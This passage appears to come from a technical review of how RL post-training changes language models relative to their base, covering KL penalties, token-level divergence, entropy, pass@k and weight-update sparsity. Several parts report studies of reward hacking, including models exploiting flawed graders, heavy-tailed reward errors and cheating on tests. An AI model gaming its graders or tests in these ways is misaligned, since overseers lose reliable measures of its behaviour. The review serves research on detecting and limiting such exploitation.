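When an agent acts over many steps, small differences in its choices can lead it into very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore distinguishes divergence in action distributions, which compares two policies' choices at each step, from divergence in occupancy measures, which compares how often they reach each state. One of its tests used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, with a training reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

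The table shows the true reward for patient health, in thousands, at each method's best penalty strength. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| RL with no penalty | −599.0 |
| RL with KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| RL with KL penalty on states and actions reached | −48.9 |

The action penalty prevented a disaster but did not improve on the base. It did much better in a traffic simulator, where its true reward was −1.33 thousand, compared with −2.28 thousand for the base and −1.25 thousand for the occupancy penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for almost any penalty on action divergence, there is an environment where a policy scores better on the penalized objective and worse on the true reward.

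For a single chat response, the two kinds of KL are equal, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. They can differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations. Part of the gap comes from averaging, because the action penalty in these experiments is a discounted average over steps and can stay small while differences build up. But the total KL over an agent's whole run limits how much the states it reaches can differ from the base's, because the environment follows the same rules for both policies and adds nothing to the log ratio.

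### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Measured reward can also increase hugely with a tiny KL if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme overestimates are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high reward with a KL close to zero, while being no more useful than the base model.

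Suppose one in a billion of the base model's responses gets a reward above 1,000 by mistake. Training the model to produce such responses 1% of the time adds about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base of 0.15 nats. If one response in 10<sup>18</sup> mistakenly gets more than a million, producing those once in 100,000 responses adds the same amount with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. With light-tailed errors, however, the possible gain in reward shrinks to zero as the KL does.

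The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would fool Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, because the base model gives it such a low probability, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't exclude rare large errors. In RLVR, a pass-or-fail reward rules out such errors because it is bounded, so an exploit has to become common before it raises the average much.

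### Recent tests of the penalty

Exploits become common in RLVR, and recent work suggests that a KL penalty is a crude defense against them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with an exploitable grader. Without a penalty, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of responses under one system prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit but also blocked most of the useful learning, keeping accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

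*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why rare bad outputs can spread despite a KL penalty. If a grader overrates these outputs by some margin, ideal KL-penalized training multiplies their odds by exp(margin/coefficient). With a margin of 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the factor is 22,026. A bad output that the base produces about once in 22,000 responses would then make up half of the RL model's responses, at a KL of only 4.3 nats. Checking the grader on ordinary samples from the base would rarely reveal the problem. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes and flattery, correcting the grader with such samples did not stop the model from exploiting the grader's errors, but using samples chosen to include more rare outputs reduced the exploitation.

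A KL penalty can do harm when the base model behaves worse than the trained model would without the penalty. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), RL was already reducing the share of exploits, and raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 cancelled this reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues instead steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where they argue exploits tend to lie (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Their method did better than a KL penalty on several tasks without holding the model close to its base.

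### What a small KL guarantees

A small reverse KL does guarantee something. If the base model shows a behavior with probability q, and the RL model shows it with probability α, their total KL is at least the KL between those two frequencies. A budget of K nats therefore requires

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q} \le K$$

The table gives the highest α that satisfies this.

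| Probability under the base | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
| 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> | 0.045% | 0.45% | 4.4% | 8.8% |

These are worst cases, which RL need not reach. An outcome will stay improbable if its probability under the base is small enough, but how small depends on the budget. At 10 nats, even a behavior with a one-in-a-billion base probability could appear in half of all responses. To guarantee that a behavior stays below 1%, its base probability would have to be under about 10<sup>−437</sup>. One particular long passage can easily be that improbable, but a disposition usually isn't, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of every response that would express it.

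The guarantee also holds only on average over the prompts measured. An average of 0.1 nats could come from 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest.

Suppose developers sample a million responses from the base model and none shows a particular bad behavior. They can then be about 95% confident that the base model's rate of that behavior is below three in a million. This bound guarantees that the RL model shows the behavior less than 1% of the time on the same prompts only if the total KL per response is below about 0.07 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, a response reaches that limit in about seven tokens.

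## Where in a response the two models differ

A figure such as 0.01 nats per token is an average over all positions in a response. The base and RL models give almost the same next-token probabilities at most positions, but clearly different ones at a few. Three 2026 studies located these few positions and tested how much of RL's effect depends on them.

### Comparing the models token by token

The method starts with a response written by the RL model. Both models receive the prompt and the first part of the response, and each outputs its probabilities for the next token. Researchers calculate the divergence between the two distributions, then move forward one token in the existing response and repeat. This gives a separate divergence value for every position.

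Both models have to process the same text, because if each generated its own, the texts would soon diverge and leave no matching positions to compare. But the shared text also makes the models look more alike than they are in use. Suppose the RL model opens with "Okay, let me check each case" where the base model would usually have given a bare answer. From then on, the base model is continuing a careful solution that it would rarely have started. Similar predictions from the two models there show that the base model can continue such a solution, but not how often it would start one.

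### Most positions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, and two RL models trained from it. One was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, a GRPO variant with no KL penalty and a looser cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each problem in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems. At each position, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can range from 0 to about 0.693.

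On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. It was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little near the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. But in individual responses, large divergences also appeared sporadically throughout. Divergence was similarly sparse in three other models, including one from Mistral, and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

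The main figures could exaggerate this sparsity because they use truncated distributions, which keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% of the probability. If the base model gives a token 75% and the RL model gives it 99%, both truncated distributions contain only that token, and the measured divergence is zero. If only one other token were possible, the KL divergence between the full distributions would be 0.24 nats. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions, so truncation doesn't explain the result.

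SFT of the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed far more positions than RL did, and the divergence was higher along the entire response. This comparison varies both the training method and the source of the text, because the SFT model learned from another model's writing while the RL model learned from its own. Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar text rather than from imitation as a training method.

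The base model's uncertainty partly predicts where RL changes it. At most positions with little divergence, the base model was already confident, meaning that its next-token entropy was low. SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where entropy was high, but DAPO's were not, since it also overrode some confident predictions. Context matters more than the particular word. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, yet most occurrences of "the" showed hardly any divergence.

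RL mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. The base model gave that token a probability below 1% at about 5% of these positions under DAPO and at almost none under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues caution that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter, since the stronger model made more of them.

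### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the divergent positions cause the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues had the two models generate responses together. In the forward test, the base model generates the response, but the RL model supplies the token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold, and the base model continues from there. The reverse test swaps the models' roles. The table shows how many tokens per response had to change to recover RL's gain in the forward test or erase it in the reverse test.

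| Problems and RL recipe | Main writer | Tokens changed | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
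| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

These counts exclude positions where the other model intervened without changing the token. Including them raises the first row from 38 to 75 tokens and the third from 280 to 410.

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect when the model writing the response finished it without further swaps. Most of the base model's tokens that led the RL model to a wrong answer looked reasonable to a human reader, and some were near-synonyms of the tokens they replaced.

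The forward test can be expected to recover RL's accuracy at a low enough threshold, because the mixture turns into the RL model as the threshold approaches zero. Meng and colleagues prove that if the base model writes only where the KL at that token is at most ε, the mixture's KL from the RL model is at most ε times the expected number of tokens the base model writes. With ε at 0.03 nats and 950 such tokens, this bound is 28.5 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The experiments were therefore needed, and they were informative because they showed how few tokens had to change.

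*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and RL models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on MATH-500. The researchers ran both models over responses written by the base model and recorded where their most likely tokens differed. At 1.0% to 4.0% of positions, the RL model's most likely token was ranked second to fifth by the base model. When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the RL model's at every disagreement, accuracy matched the RL model's exactly. This match was guaranteed because they always took each model's most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the RL model's response.

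As a control, they replaced tokens with random alternatives from the base model's top 20. Accuracy was no better than the base model's, and often worse, so the choice of token matters as well as the position. In another test, they used the RL model's token wherever the base model's entropy passed a threshold, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This applied to 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens and recovered all of RL's accuracy gain for one pair of models and much of it for the others. The base model's uncertainty therefore predicts fairly well where RL will change the token, but not which token will replace it.

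Counting changes in the top token is a cruder measure than divergence. A token whose probability goes from 60% to 99% doesn't count as a change, while one that goes from 49.9% to 50.1% does. The paper's table shows that the promoted token is outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, although the text says it is always in the top five. At the higher rate, an 830-token response would have about one such token, which could matter if a few tokens decide the outcome.

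Akgül and colleagues conclude that RL for reasoning is "sparse policy selection, not capability learning", and support this by getting similar results without RL. They sampled 1,000 base-model solutions to 50 problems and trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights. At high-entropy positions, the training made tokens from correct solutions more likely and tokens from incorrect ones less likely. A penalty kept the model close to its base everywhere else. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6% for about $5 of computing. Two published RL models trained from the same base scored 65.6% and 73.2%.

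Another adapter, trained to copy the RL model's probabilities on 100 problems, matched the RL model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks with under 0.5% as many parameters as the base model. These results are good evidence that the mathematical gain is simple to reproduce. But the benchmarks leave most behavior unmeasured, so the adapter may not reproduce everything else RL changed.

### Swapping only the opening

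In some models, nearly all of the gain in accuracy depends on how the response begins. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data is public. The base model scored 42% on MATH-500. When the researchers started each response with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", it scored 78%, compared with 75% for an RL model trained from it. In the researchers' own RL run, the probability of this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. The KL between the base and RL models peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards, whichever model had written the text.

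The researchers then had one model write the opening, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and the other write the rest:

| Opening | Rest of response | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% | 4,625 |
| Base | RL | 43.7% | 8,380 |
| RL | RL | 75.1% | 9,408 |
| RL | Base | 77.7% | 6,831 |

On these problems, accuracy depended far more on the opening than on which model wrote the rest. When the base model continued the RL model's opening, it scored 0.777, against 0.751 for the RL model, and sampling noise could account for the difference. The RL model lost nearly all of its advantage when it continued the base model's opening.

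The RL model wrote 81% more than the base model after a base opening and 38% more after an RL opening. RL had therefore also changed how the model continues a response, even though the KL at later positions was small and the change wasn't visible in accuracy.

Opening with "Okay" works because of the training data. The word begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues repeated part of the mid-training with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. The score when opening with "Chicken" was then 37.2% instead of 2.4%, about the same as with "Okay". All scores were lower after this shorter training run. The opening seems to trigger a way of working that the model learned before RL.

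The same pattern appears in the weights. Wang and colleagues split the LoRA updates from their RL run into separate directions and checked which output tokens each one favored. In one matrix in the last layer, two directions made up 55.9% of the update's squared size, and both favored paragraph breaks and forms of "Okay". At the start of a response, only one or two directions accounted for most of the update's effect in each matrix studied, although the LoRA setup allowed 64.

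They also edited a single matrix in the base model's last layer to make the opening more likely, without any RL. With G as the direction that raises the opening's log probability fastest, and C as a matrix that records which inputs are common in ordinary text, the edit is

$$\Delta W \propto G\,C^{-1}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of C makes the edit small along directions that ordinary text uses. The researchers increased the edit's size until the opening's average probability reached 0.95 on the mathematics prompts used to fit the edit. Accuracy came close to the level reached by supplying the opening, and the model still predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before. An average distance measured on web text would therefore have been small, even though the edit greatly changed performance in mathematics.

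The opening doesn't always matter this much. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much, and they added only two or three points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote out solutions unprompted. All the RL models in the swaps were trained directly from a base model, and longer post-training may add abilities that no opening can draw out of the base model. Meng and colleagues had to change hundreds of tokens to recover DAPO's gain, so its effect went well beyond the first few words.

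### From few tokens to little change

A mean over tokens can be tiny even when a few tokens determine the outcome. Raising the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 requires a KL of at least 0.68 nats. That total is already small, and averaged over a 7,000-token response it is only about 0.0001 nats per token. Reporting the largest values and their positions would reveal a change like this.

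A model can change substantially even if few tokens change. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a web summary by Qwen Pilot, the team behind the paper, concludes that the RL policy "behaves almost identically to the base policy" except at a few decision points. This is a fair description of a typical position in a shared text, but the models differ much more when each writes its own response. One solved about 8% of the AIME 2024 problems and the other about 45%.

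These studies support the narrower claim that if the base model can finish a correct solution after a few tokens from the RL model, it already had most of the ability it needed. The small-update argument, however, is about dispositions, meaning which of the available behaviors a model tends to produce, and "policy selection" is a change in those dispositions.

It is not yet known whether dispositions depend on a few tokens in this way, because the swapping experiments scored answers to mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues tested refusals in the Olmo base model, using 200 unsafe requests. When its reply began with a space and "Okay,", it refused 38.3% of them and gave harmful responses to 42.4%. With a period and a blank line in place of the space, it refused 81.9% and gave harmful responses to 0.2%. But in two Qwen3 base models, the blank-line opening made refusals less common. The opening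 can affect refusal, but the researchers supplied these openings themselves and did not test whether RL makes either one more common in replies to harmful requests.

Other dispositions may be spread across many positions. A model could become more flattering through slight increases in the probability of agreeable words at hundreds of positions, none of which would pass a divergence threshold of 0.1. Cross-sampling could help distinguish dispositions that are spread out from those concentrated at a few positions. Researchers could take a base model and an RL model that cheat on a task at different rates, swap tokens at the positions where the models diverge most, and count how many swaps it takes for the cheating to appear or disappear.

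## Output entropy and the range of answers

Developers routinely log output entropy during RL training because it takes little compute and needs only the model in training. In many runs, entropy drops steeply at the start and stays low, which researchers call entropy collapse. The size of the drop cannot measure how far the model has moved from its base, although such a measure would help the small-update argument.

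### Entropy of tokens and of answers

Token entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the earlier two-token example, the base model's probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) have an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the RL model's (0.8, 0.2) have 0.500. The drop of 0.193 equals the reverse KL exactly, but only because the base model was indifferent between the tokens. In general,

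$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = -H(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{RL}}(v)\,\log \pi_{\text{base}}(v)$$

and only the second term involves the base model.

Suppose instead that RL changes the probabilities of the two tokens from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The entropy is 0.325 nats before and after, while the KL is about 1.76 nats. If the first token begins a refusal and the second begins a harmful answer, the model now complies nine times in ten instead of once. A change in entropy on a fixed text shows that the model has changed, but constant entropy doesn't rule out a change.

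The entropy in training logs is usually averaged over the model's current responses rather than a fixed text, so it can change because the responses got longer or changed format. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) adds that the usual average mixes successful and failed responses, so a drop might come from fewer errors or from the loss of useful alternative solutions.

Researchers can also measure diversity over whole responses. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines answer-level entropy by sampling many responses to a problem, extracting the final answers and applying the entropy formula to their frequencies. If six of ten responses give one answer, three give another and the last gives a different one, the answer entropy is 0.898 nats. Token and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that some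 RLVR models had higher average token entropy than their base but lower answer entropy, meaning that their final answers varied less even though their next-token probabilities were more spread out.

### Why training usually lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the change in entropy from one small policy-gradient step. With η as the step size and Adv(v) as the token's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward, the change is approximately

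$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\; \pi(v)\,\mathrm{Adv}(v)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the tokens that earn more reward are already more likely. For example, suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0. The advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, the covariance is 0.071, and entropy falls by 0.071η. If the second token earns the reward instead, entropy rises by the same amount. It keeps rising over later steps until the two tokens are equally likely, and then it falls. A run that turns a rare behavior into the usual one can therefore end with the same entropy it started with.

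On math problems, a pretrained model already tends to favor correct continuations, so the covariance is usually positive. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier problems. A few tokens had much higher covariance than the rest. At the first step, the top 0.02% averaged 5.654, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

The derivation assumes that each token in each context has its own adjustable score, whereas a real network shares its weights across all of them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports entropy changes that contradict the covariance prediction and depend on clipping, a limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards, training only on correct responses lowers entropy and training only on incorrect ones raises it. *Understanding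 Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies from 2026 that report other causes, including the reuse of old samples and premature confidence at a few decision points.

### The reward-entropy formula

Cui and colleagues also found a strikingly regular relation between entropy and accuracy. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty or any entropy control. Validation accuracy R and entropy H followed

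$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with a and b fitted for each model and dataset. With made-up values of 0.2 for a and 0.6 for b, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 nats raises accuracy from 27% to 38%. Using up the remaining entropy would add only two points, because the formula's ceiling is b − a, or 40%. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

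The formula describes one kind of training run. Cui and colleagues say it may not be universal, and it no longer holds when they apply their remedy, a KL penalty on only the tokens with the highest covariance. The penalty kept entropy more than ten times higher than in ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. High entropy alone was not enough, since rewarding the model directly for entropy stabilized entropy but did not beat the other baselines.

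Later work supports this. In the Qwen2.5-3B runs in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with average entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes some runs where low entropy was "productive sharpening" and another where entropy did not fall but accuracy went up and down.

### A minority of uncertain tokens

Entropy is also very uneven across tokens, which the average doesn't show. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", where the reasoning could branch.

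They then trained three Qwen3 base models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as it did when trained on every token, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.71 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.04 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on the other 80% made performance much worse.

The positions where the model is uncertain also stayed mostly the same after RL. On text written by the final RL version of Qwen3-14B, 86.67% of the positions in that model's top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth, compared with 20% expected by chance. This overlap offers only limited support for the small-update argument because it measures where the models are uncertain, not which tokens they favor. If a position goes from 60–40 in favor of one token to 60–40 in favor of the other, the overlap stays the same. *Sparse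 but Critical* also found that a stronger RL recipe overrode some of the base model's confident predictions, so changes aren't confined to the uncertain positions.

### Keeping entropy up

Developers can hold entropy steady or raise it during RL. The best-known method is clip-higher, from *DAPO* (2025). GRPO normally stops reinforcing a rewarded token once its probability has risen 20% above its value when the responses were sampled. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, but the limit has no effect on a token at 0.9, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. A token rising at the maximum rate then needs 16 rounds of sampling to go from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22. In DAPO's tests, the higher limit kept entropy higher and responses more varied.

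*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains mathematically the same asymmetry, in which the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower one increases it. *Magistral* (2025), a report from Mistral, found that raising the upper limit maintained entropy in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, where a direct entropy bonus had failed to do so. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, however, training with a raised upper limit later became unstable.

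*Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, combined several controls in a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. The upper clipping limit was 40%, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0001 helped sustain entropy. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, only delayed the collapse in entropy. The developers also periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to a recent copy of the model in training, so the logged KL didn't measure the distance from the original base.

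Entropy often falls during RL, but it doesn't have to. If it stays flat, that may reflect the controls on entropy more than how far the model has moved from its base.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

Pass@k measures the range of a model's abilities more directly. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

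$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

To estimate it, researchers draw n responses, with n at least k, and count the correct ones, c. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the standard unbiased formula, which is one minus the share of possible groups of k responses that contain no correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the first reliable but loses the second:

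| Model | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

### The dispute over new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. RL models led at small k, and their base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Among the GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. Lower entropy in the RL models doesn't fully explain it either, because raising the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the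 base model's helped only slightly. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model bounds what RL can achieve.

The main challenge came from work on prolonged training. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued that longer RL widens the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base. Wu and colleagues tested two checkpoints from that project, ProRL, along with other RL models. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 responses per question and counted the questions each model solved at least once. ProRL's base model was distilled, meaning it had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

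| RL model | Both solve | Only the RL model | Only its base | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, though on three puzzle tasks ProRL-1.5B-v1 stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance, since a model that solves a question on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192.

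Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to the training schedule. A typical run samples eight responses per problem. One success in eight suggests a pass@256 of almost 1, so further training on that problem can't expand the range of problems the model can solve, but it can narrow the model's set of solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

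They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. This is weaker evidence for new abilities than it sounds, because a problem with a 0.5% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 28% of the time. A more convincing result is that when they restricted updates to problems with no success among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

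By late 2026, the argument is mostly about what the crossover means. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) holds that RLVR without outside exploration can only reweight what the base model already contains. It also argues that controlling average entropy is a poor remedy, because easy problems benefit from sharpening while borderline ones need their entropy preserved. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) treats a crossover as a sign of how training redistributed probability across problems, not as an absolute ceiling. Longer training doesn't settle the question either, since NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and sometimes reversed.

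The evidence suggests that common RL recipes, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly make existing solutions more reliable, while losing some and adding a few. It doesn't show a fixed limit on what RL can add. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so "outside the base's reach" always means that the base didn't find a solution within a certain number of attempts. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would complete the task about once in 4.5 million attempts. If RL raised the success rate per step to 98%, the model would complete the task more than half the time. Whether that counts as a new ability depends largely on how the term is defined.

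### Range and entropy as evidence about dispositions

RL can greatly change a model's dispositions even when its answers stay within the base model's range. On a hard graph-coloring task, Wu and colleagues found that RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, while both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The same arithmetic applies to misbehavior. If a base model cheats once in a thousand responses and the RL model cheats in half, both will almost certainly cheat at least once in 10,000 responses, so a measure of range would show no difference between them.

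There is little evidence connecting entropy to alignment-relevant dispositions. The closest result comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. This result is a correlation, and although miscalibration matters to anyone who relies on a model's stated or implied confidence, it is very different from deception or cheating. Cui and colleagues and Yue and colleagues scored their models on reasoning tasks, so their entropy results don't show whether a model refuses harmful requests or games its tests.

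## Weight changes: size, sparsity and rank

The update is the RL model's weights minus the base model's. Anyone with both checkpoints can compute it without running either model, so unlike KL divergence and entropy, it doesn't depend on which prompts researchers choose. Many claims that RL barely changes a model are based on this difference. But the update contains billions of numbers, and the several ways to summarize it can give conflicting results.

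### Measures of an update

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, each of which multiplies a list of activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For a weight matrix W, the update ΔW is a matrix of the same shape. Its effect splits into perpendicular directions. An input along one of these directions comes out stretched by a factor called a singular value, written σ and numbered from the largest down. Two common measures of size are

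$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_2 = \sigma_1$$

The Frobenius norm, on the left, is the length of the update treated as one long vector. The spectral norm, on the right, is the most the update can change the matrix's output for an input of length one. Researchers often divide the update's norm by the norm of W, which gives relative figures such as the 0.0003 for RL in Granite-3.3.

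Sparsity is the share of weights that changed by no more than a stated threshold. Exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values of the update. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the update's size. It has several definitions. One of the simplest, the stable rank, is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm.

The table applies these measures to three made-up updates to a 4 × 4 matrix.

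| Update | Unchanged weights | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Exact rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 75% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0% | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 on the diagonal, 0.5 elsewhere | 0% | 2.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.01 |

The diagonal and uniform updates have the same length, but the diagonal one is sparse and has full rank, while the uniform one changes every weight and has rank 1. The update in the bottom row has an exact rank of 4, even though one direction accounts for nearly all of it. Training noise usually makes every singular value nonzero, so a high exact rank is weak evidence that an update is spread across many directions.

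### Few weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, covering seven training algorithms. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 10<sup>−5</sup>. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a pretrained model for over 8,000 steps, 86.0% of weights were unchanged.

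Across layers, nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. In the four models they checked, the average rank of the updates was over 99% of the maximum. An RL update therefore looks more like the diagonal example than the uniform one.

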